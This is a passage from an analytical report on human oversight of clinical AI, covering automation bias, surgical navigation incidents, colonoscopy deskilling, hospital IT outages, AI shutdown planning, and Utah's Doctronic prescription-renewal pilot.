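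### Making disagreement more accurate

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. This was true of physicians as well as laypeople, and the effect was particularly strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation first. These findings support having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

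Such a record would also let a hospital measure both kinds of mistake. Suppose doctors changed 50 of their initial diagnoses in a month after seeing the AI's, and later results showed that 35 changes were corrections and 15 were new errors. The advice then did more good than harm, and the 15 cases would show where doctors trust it too readily. But the doctor has to make a full diagnosis before she sees the advice, so the AI saves her no time. That is acceptable for a difficult diagnosis but defeats the purpose of a tool bought to reduce the hospital's workload.

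Another approach is to show clinicians how reliable each piece of advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* by randomly assigning 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

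The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and compared different things. The physicians got the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it is unclear from the overall result which one helped. It is also unclear whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both.

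The ratings depend on the other models detecting the error. A second model can probably detect an error that a researcher inserted into the first model's answer more easily than one that both models would make. Several mammography programs may similarly all miss the same faint tumour. If the models share an error, a green signal could make physicians more confident in the wrong answer. Repeating the trial with errors that ChatGPT made unprompted would be useful.

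A hospital could run its own version of these experiments by occasionally showing clinicians a case with a known answer and wrong AI advice, then revealing the test before anyone acted on the decision. It should also plant some surprising but correct advice, because otherwise a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. One doctor's results would be imprecise. A doctor who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Pooling 100 tests across a department would narrow the interval to roughly 71% to 87% at the same detection rate.

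For treatment decisions, simulation is safer than slipping false cases into a ward's records. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* had doctors examine a mannequin and the data of six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse then asked which fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give over the next hour. The AI advice was safe in some cases and unsafe in others, and in a pilot 93% of doctors' ratings of the advice matched the designers' own. This agreement is essential because following planted advice counts as a mistake only if experts agree that the advice is wrong.

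Clinicians cannot act as a safeguard if they have no time to disagree with the system. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor who received 60 recommendations a day and took two minutes to check each would spend two hours a day on checking. Time alone is not enough, because the physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many doctors get with a real patient, and faulty advice still misled them. A hospital would do better to focus the available time on cases where errors are likely or would be harmful than to spread it over every case.

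The endocrinologist's dilemma is a reason for hospitals to change how they treat disagreement with AI advice. The Radiological Society of North America reports Dratsch's suggestion that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. But if a hospital demands a written justification only for overrides, accountability encourages doctors to follow the AI, because a doctor who follows bad advice has less to explain than one who rejects good advice. The hospital could instead ask for a brief reason in a random sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations, and judge each decision by what the doctor knew at the time. It could also state that a reasonable override will not count against the doctor if the AI later proves right. These changes would take little effort and seem fair, and their effect on accuracy would be easy to test with planted cases.

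### A surgeon and a wrong display

These remedies assume that the clinician can see some evidence for herself. During sinus surgery she may not be able to, because parts of the anatomy are out of view, and her instruments pass close to the brain and major arteries. The TruDi Navigation System shows the surgeon where the tip of the instrument is inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. The algorithm identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

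Reuters investigated the system in February 2026, in an article republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people by November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the instruments' location. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

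Reports rose from under three a year to about 25, but this does not establish that AI caused the increase. Reuters does not give the number of operations. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and it cautions that reports often lack detail and cannot by themselves show who or what was to blame. Manufacturers may also dispute reports. The FDA received at least 16 claims that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, but this was its own assessment, and it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

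Both stroke patients sued in Texas, and their suits were ongoing when Reuters published. The first patient alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. That patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", which supplies the brain. Reuters could not see the records because a court order protects them. The second patient alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of it. The same surgeon performed both operations, which makes it harder to separate the software's contribution from other factors in the operating room.

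Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra.

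Whatever caused these injuries, a surgeon can reject a wrong position on a screen only if something else contradicts it. Telling her to stay alert adds little when the display is her main evidence of where the instrument is. She needs a check from outside the system, as the pump wearer does. For example, before working near an artery, she can again touch a landmark she can see directly and compare its true position with the one on the screen. This check can miss errors, since a display can be accurate at one point and wrong a centimetre away. To find out whether the AI made the display less accurate, investigators would need the recorded positions from each operation, scans showing where the injury occurred, and the rate of such injuries per operation before and after the software changed.

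## Returning to manual care after skill loss or a system outage

If a hospital decides that a surgeon's navigation display is unreliable, it can switch the display off and have her operate as she did before. Plans to return to manual care usually assume, as this one does, that the clinician still has the skill and that everything else she needs is working. Research on colonoscopy gives some reason to worry about skill loss, and hospital computer outages have shown how much can stop working at once.

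### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when endoscopists used to such a tool work without it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through too little use.

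Four Polish clinics introduced the tool in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. The team compared about three months before the introduction with three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies in the later period. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

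| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, no AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a tool become less focused and less motivated when they have to work without it. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while AI marked the screen.

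The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the clinics introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients examined without AI were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate. The fall in the rate remained after the team adjusted for sex and age, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The team also had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

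The rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's smaller fall could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the clinics that started highest could be explained by the tendency of unusually high rates to move back towards the average.

Even with AI switched on, the endoscopists' adenoma detection rate was no better than it had been before the clinics introduced AI. This is also puzzling, because if they had merely come to depend on the tool, they should have done well when they had it. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists had become less careful in general. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so it is unclear how much the fall in detection mattered to patients.

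*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study can't show that AI caused it.

### Replies and the Norwegian trial

In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of unaided skill may be a reasonable trade. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider the trade unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that their study is a source of hypotheses, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

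A larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which can be calculated without a laboratory confirming the type of growth.

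| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a growth after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The interval also overlaps with the Polish study's (0.53 to 0.89).

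The Polish endoscopists also still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, ending once people return to unaided work. That would reassure a hospital retiring a tool more than one facing a sudden outage. The Norwegian figures average each endoscopist's results over the whole final period, so they could hide a drop in performance in the first few days.

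Other studies are mildly encouraging. In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that the study lasted three years, long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study from Kraków, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained without it, but it covered only six endoscopists.

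Lasting skill loss therefore looks unlikely in experienced endoscopists after a few months of using AI, but a temporary loss remains possible. Neither finding is strong evidence about longer use. The Norwegian endoscopists each did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, few compared with years of daily use. They also kept examining every patient themselves. Radiologists whose software clears normal chest X-rays stop seeing those images, so they might lose more skill.

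### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Staff had to repair each affected computer by hand, which took some organizations days. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a project that was already monitoring American hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware. Every few hours, the project's software contacted computers at hospitals that used Epic's record system and recorded which ones did not respond.

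Researchers detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). One of their two methods recorded 128 failures on July 19, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks. Of 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to scans and patient records, and systems that monitor babies' heartbeats during labour. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% of the outages lasted more than 48 hours.

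This method measures whether computers responded, not what happened to patients. Some hospitals may have had workarounds that kept care going, and others may have had failures that outsiders could not detect. Still, the outage exposes a weakness in any plan to "go back to reading without AI". Radiologists must be able to open the images to read them, so the plan fails if the same fault takes down both the AI and the image archive.

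### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware locks an organization's computers until the organization pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on patient outcomes, linking a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. An earlier version of the paper covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Neprash and colleagues compared these hospitals with others attacked at least five weeks later, reasoning that the exact date of an attack is close to random.

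Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes results showing that the number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among people already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. If 30 of 1,000 such patients would normally have died, that means 40 or 41 deaths. Looking only at people already admitted makes the finding more convincing, because the attack could not have changed who was in that group, whereas it does change who arrives later, as ambulances go elsewhere.

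Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. Several of the harms they list come from manual procedures that depended on information in the computer:

- Cancer staff had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.
- Doctors missed injuries because they could not easily look at the images.
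- If nobody recorded a drug allergy on admission, the ward was unlikely to discover it later.

At one hospital, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure sores rose from 2.1% to 3.1%. In posts collected from Reddit, nurses described giving patients bells and whistles to use after the call alarms failed. Nobody has verified those posts, but staff sometimes wrote there because they feared losing their jobs if they complained at work.

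Sending patients to other hospitals has limits. The earlier version of the Medicare study found that neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients with no detectable rise in deaths. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests in which survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. Cardiac arrests are uncommon, so the figures probably come from few patients, but an average over all admissions could easily miss such an effect. Rural patients also have fewer alternatives, and their nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far away as it was for urban patients.

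This evidence concerns hospital computing in general, and none of the outage studies isolates the effect of losing AI, so they are only indirect evidence about switching off an AI tool. A hospital that turns off its X-ray AI still has the X-rays, the records and the telephones, so the harm would probably be much smaller than in a full outage. The studies are more relevant to failures in which AI stops along with everything else. They also show what a manual procedure needs to work.

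### Who may switch a tool off

Hospitals have begun to plan for shutting off AI tools. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, an American health system, and other hospital technology leaders want a way to shut off an AI tool to be designed before the tool is launched. At Michigan, by contrast, complaints from nurses prompted the pause of the Epic sepsis alerts.

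Suppose a hospital takes 800 chest X-rays a day. Its AI clears 300 of them as normal, and five radiologists read 100 each. The hospital's plan has to name someone who can switch the AI off at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and the radiologist on duty is the obvious choice. She should be able to stop it immediately on reasonable suspicion, but only a committee should be able to turn it back on. A needless stop adds some reading time, while waiting for a committee to meet before stopping the AI could lead to hundreds more doubtful reports. The same rule would be wrong for an insulin pump, because the wearer needs another source of insulin within an hour of stopping it.

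The plan should also define when to stop the tool, so that the radiologist doesn't have to find the courage to decide alone. For example, she might stop it if it has cleared two X-rays showing a collapsed lung in a week, or if the share of X-rays it clears moves outside its usual range. Somebody should also test turning the tool off, because if X-rays reach the radiologists only through its sorting queue, turning it off could leave 300 images a day where nobody will look at them.

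Turning a tool off can mean stopping the software or only hiding its output from staff. Michigan's sepsis model kept calculating in the background, which later allowed researchers to study it. Hiding the output is usually the better choice if the problem is poor accuracy. If the tool has a security problem or is slowing other systems, it has to stop completely.

### Telling staff and starting the manual procedure

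Doctors who don't know that the tool is off may assume that no alert means no problem. A notice should therefore appear where the result would have been, for example "AI off since 02:10, no radiologist has read this X-ray". A general email is easy to miss, and hospitals have lost email, paging and telephones together during cyberattacks. The plan needs a channel that doesn't depend on the hospital's network, such as a paper list of personal mobile numbers or a person who walks round the wards.

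The message has to name the replacement procedure. For the X-rays, that could be "radiologists read everything, emergency department first". For a sepsis alert, it might be a nurse's check of vital signs every four hours. Staff in some attacked hospitals lost their instructions for urgent conditions because these were on the internal website, so each ward needs printed instructions. It also needs paper forms and a recent offline list of patients' drugs, allergies and treatment so far. Without such a list, the cancer staff had to rely on memory.

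Some replacements depend on other hospitals, which may have the same problem. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in 2017, infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. If a whole region buys its AI from one company, a faulty update could leave every hospital needing extra radiologists on the same day. The American Hospital Association recommends planning for ransomware regionally and combining emergency, cyber-response and recovery plans.

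### Five radiologists and the work of eight

With the AI off, the invented hospital has 800 X-rays to read and five radiologists who can read 500. It would need eight. Unless staffing or priorities change, three eighths of the X-rays go unread:

share unread = 1 − 5/8 = 37.5%

| Response | Read each day | Left unread each day |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 300 |
| Each radiologist works a quarter longer | 625 | 175 |
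| The hospital borrows two radiologists | 700 | 100 |
| Two borrowed radiologists, and all seven work a quarter longer | 875 | 0 |

These figures assume that the radiologists read as fast as they did before the hospital bought the AI. If they have become 10% slower, the five of them read 450 images a day and leave 350 unread. They might also read at the old speed but miss more abnormalities, which would not appear in a count of unread images.

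Which X-rays are read first matters as much as how many are read. If 240 of the 800 X-rays are urgent, five radiologists can read all of those and 260 of the other 560. Reading the urgent ones first protects the sickest patients, but some of the people waiting will have an unsuspected tumour. The hospital should set a maximum wait for the 300 unread X-rays and make sure that those patients' doctors know they haven't been read.

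The backlog also lasts longer than the outage. After five days with no extra help, 1,500 X-rays are waiting. When the AI returns, it and the five radiologists can again handle 800 a day, which is exactly the number that arrives, so the backlog never shrinks. If each radiologist reads 110 a day instead of 100, the five of them and the AI can deal with 850, which is 50 more than arrive, and the hospital catches up in 30 days. In general,

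days to catch up = backlog / (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

A hospital that has cut its staff to match the AI's savings has almost nothing in the denominator.

Overtime can cover a weekend, but it is a poor plan for a long cyberattack. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports an average of more than 24 days on downtime procedures after a successful attack. The hospital could instead keep more radiologists than it needs on a normal day, contract with outside readers who use separate systems, or decide in advance which examinations to postpone. All three options have costs that should be counted when calculating what the AI saves.

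### Work in progress and the tool's return

The radiologist who switches the tool off on Wednesday morning also has to consider the X-rays it has cleared since its last successful check. If that check was on Monday morning, about 600 are in doubt. Re-reading them takes one radiologist six days, on top of the daily shortage. She could start with patients whose symptoms persist and those about to have treatment that depends on a normal result. X-rays that were in the AI's queue when it stopped should go to a person, with their original arrival times so that they don't lose their place.

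Someone has to find the cause of the failure before the tool returns to use, because a restart may clear the symptom and leave the fault. Once the tool is repaired, the hospital can run it silently while radiologists read the same X-rays without seeing its answers. This adds little work because they have to read those X-rays anyway. If they are working in order of urgency and may not reach every X-ray, the comparison should still include some routine ones, since those are the ones the tool mostly clears.

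Even if the tool clears n X-rays and the radiologists find no missed disease in any of them, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 cleared X-rays, that limit is 1%, or three missed patients a day at this hospital. After 1,000, it is 0.3%, or about one a day. The committee should decide which limit it will accept before it sees the results, because pressure to restart will grow with the backlog.

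After a general outage, nurses will have written several days of blood pressures and test results on paper. If a sepsis model restarts before anyone enters them, it will use old values or none and could give wrong scores even though the software works properly. It is safer to enter the recent results first, then restart the tool on one ward and monitor it there before extending it to the rest.

### Drills and unaided practice

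A drill tests whether the plan works. The hospital can switch off the X-ray tool one afternoon without warning and record how long every radiologist takes to find out, where the 300 extra images go and how many patients' X-rays are still unread at six o'clock. It should also hold a drill at night, when fewer people are on duty. Tully and colleagues cite earlier research that hospitals are often badly prepared for downtime procedures and that medical errors are more likely during them. A drill can expose an outdated phone list or a missing password, but one afternoon a year will do little to maintain anyone's ability to read X-rays.

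Regular practice without AI is meant to keep clinicians able to work manually. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-off sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to wait for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel wall themselves.

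Neither letter tests the proposal, and the Polish and Norwegian studies weren't designed to. The Polish results give some reason to doubt it, because the endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell even though they did 47% of their later colonoscopies without it, far more unaided work than any hospital would schedule as practice. Perhaps switching the tool off is not enough, and people need feedback on what they missed. Or the fall may have had nothing to do with skill. These studies therefore don't show that drills or unaided practice preserve performance, but both are still sensible precautions. Drills reveal faults in the plan whatever their effect on skill, and practice has little downside if patients remain safe.

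Radiologists can practise safely by reading a batch of X-rays unaided and then checking the AI's answers before they sign the reports. The AI catches some of their mistakes, and the hospital learns which mistakes they would have made alone. Colonoscopy is harder to arrange this way because the endoscopist would have to re-examine parts of the bowel the camera has already passed.

Keeping separate records, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest, will reveal a decline only slowly. An endoscopist with a true detection rate of 28% will find adenomas in anywhere from about 19 to 37 of 100 patients by chance alone. One person's fall to 22% could therefore be due to chance, so a clinic has to pool its results. A trial testing whether practice prevents a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if endoscopists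 differ widely. Budzyń and colleagues recommend a randomized crossover trial, in which each endoscopist works under both arrangements in random order. The Norwegian study was more than large enough in total, but all its endoscopists went through the periods in the same order and none had scheduled practice while using AI.

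## Prescription renewals and clinical assistants run by language models

In a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI questions patients in a text chat and renews their prescriptions. Physicians may eventually see only a small share of these patients, whereas endoscopists still examine every patient and so can keep practising without AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), this is the first US programme in which a state lets an AI legally take part in renewal decisions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the rules that would have prevented the pilot and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

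### How the AI renews a prescription

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list of eligible drugs excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

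Suppose a man wants to renew his prescription for blood-pressure tablets. He proves his identity through an outside verification company and photographs the bottle. The software matches his name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks how he takes the drug, what it is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, and any recent illnesses or laboratory tests.

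If the patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must refer the patient to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

These checks are good at catching a wrong name or an outdated dose. They are weaker at catching problems with the patient's health, because most of that information comes from the patient, who can't report a condition he doesn't know he has, such as failing kidneys.

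### The staged reduction of physician review

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In stage two, a patient may already have the tablets when a physician finds a mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a version of this stage in which the company checks only 10% of cases. If each patient had one renewal, the company would review 100 cases instead of 1,000.

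The agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. It can also void the agreement if Doctronic breaks its obligations and offers no adequate plan to fix the problem. However, the agreement doesn't specify when the state should stop the AI. If it did stop the AI, patients would still have a fallback, because Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of many drugs, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval.

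It is doubtful whether 250 reviews are enough to justify moving to the next stage. Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is harmful. The chance that a random sample of n renewals contains no harmful one is

(1 − 0.001)^n

There is a 78% chance that the 250 reviews in the first stage would include no harmful renewals, so that stage would probably find none even if the reviewers never made a mistake. The chance of there being none in all 1,250 reviews across the first two stages is still 29%. About 3,000 reviews are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If physicians recognise only half of the harmful renewals, the chance that they find none among 250 rises to about 88%. This is a realistic concern because faulty ChatGPT advice often misled trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

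Sampling in stage three, like the random re-reading of cleared chest X-rays, will protect few patients. If the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten are harmful, a 5% sample will include one harmful renewal every two months on average. Reviewers would do better to check a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs, such as blood thinners.

### Results from the first months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the pilot's first five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720 and referred 280 to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9% (about 65 of the 720). They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

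Fierce Healthcare adds that a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because no one reviewed the renewals that the first physician had approved a second time, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask an important question.

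The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents. The company had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the state considers harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state had no solid evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

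Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in stage one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it, or the state had continued full review longer than the agreement required. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months.

### Criticism and changes

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board warned that people who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The state refused a day later. Officials argue in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a physician reviews every decision. That is a fair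 answer for stage one, but it doesn't address later stages, when there is less physician review.

Other critics also questioned whether renewals are routine. The American College of Physicians wrote that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly accepted the medical criticism. It acknowledged that Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed but not blood pressure, kidney function or a new diagnosis, and that these gaps matter most in chronic disease. It still decided against requiring a full health record, arguing that many Utah adults have no regular doctor and that clinicians and pharmacists themselves often renew prescriptions with little information.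 Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patient declined both.

Officials also argue that full records add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is not convincing, because the list includes metformin and several statins, and the memorandum itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

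The memorandum proposes tighter rules for particular drugs:

- The AI should no longer renew flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, or others of its class.
- Before renewing three drugs that prevent clots, it should ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the patient to a physician, and patients would also need regular visits and current laboratory results.
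- Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, should see a physician by day 60 and every three months after that.

It also proposes deleting a clause in which Doctronic said it could not be liable for malpractice, and lifting a damages cap that could be as low as $200. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, lists one drug removed, clearer liability terms, better use of health records and a new outside evaluation. In the slides, the state also asks the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots, so Utah's standards for Doctronic may matter well beyond prescription renewals.

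### Why text is harder to monitor than a score

Doctronic's decisions to renew or refer are fairly easy to count, but the conversations that lead to them are harder to assess, as are the notes, summaries and advice that language models write in hospitals. A hospital can eventually check a sepsis model's score against whether the patient had sepsis. But there is no single correct way to write a note, so somebody has to read it against the evidence. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that clinicians cannot keep up with this work. One vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million visits a week.

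Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, note that hospitals can't always tell when a vendor has updated a language model. They add that the usual idea of dataset shift fits these models poorly, because nobody trained them for one task in one group of patients. A hospital can't assume that such a model will slowly get worse as its patients change, or that it will behave the same way for everyone.

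Hospitals often use one model for many tasks, and each task may produce too few errors to attract attention. Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the ability they share, such as summarizing or translating. In their example, a hospital uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but only the combined reports show that this happens when the input is too long.

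A hypothetical example shows the advantage of combining counts from three tasks. Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs from each task every month and normally find four omissions per task. One month they find eight in each. Chance alone would produce eight or more omissions in a given task about one month in 20, so reviewers could easily dismiss any single result. Chance would produce a combined total of 24 or more only about once in 700 months.

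Pooling can also hide a problem. If only the patient instructions get worse, the total rises from 12 to 16, but a total of 16 or more would occur by chance about one month in six. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They have not tested whether their proposed framework finds faults sooner.

Like van de Sande and colleagues, they recommend regular practice without AI, because a failing model is hard to take offline once staff have lost the skills to work without it. A shared model also needs more backup than a single-purpose tool, because switching it off stops every task that depends on it. In the example, staff would have to write the summaries, notes and instructions by hand on the same day.

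### Seven versions of a health-record assistant

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical tests Hyperscribe, its system that listens to a visit and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, or lists of what a good note should contain, for 823 cases, with two clinicians working independently on each case. The team then generated about 57,000 notes with seven versions of Hyperscribe and scored them against rubrics. Engineers had to test changes this way before releasing them.

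| Version | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Section-by-section detection | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
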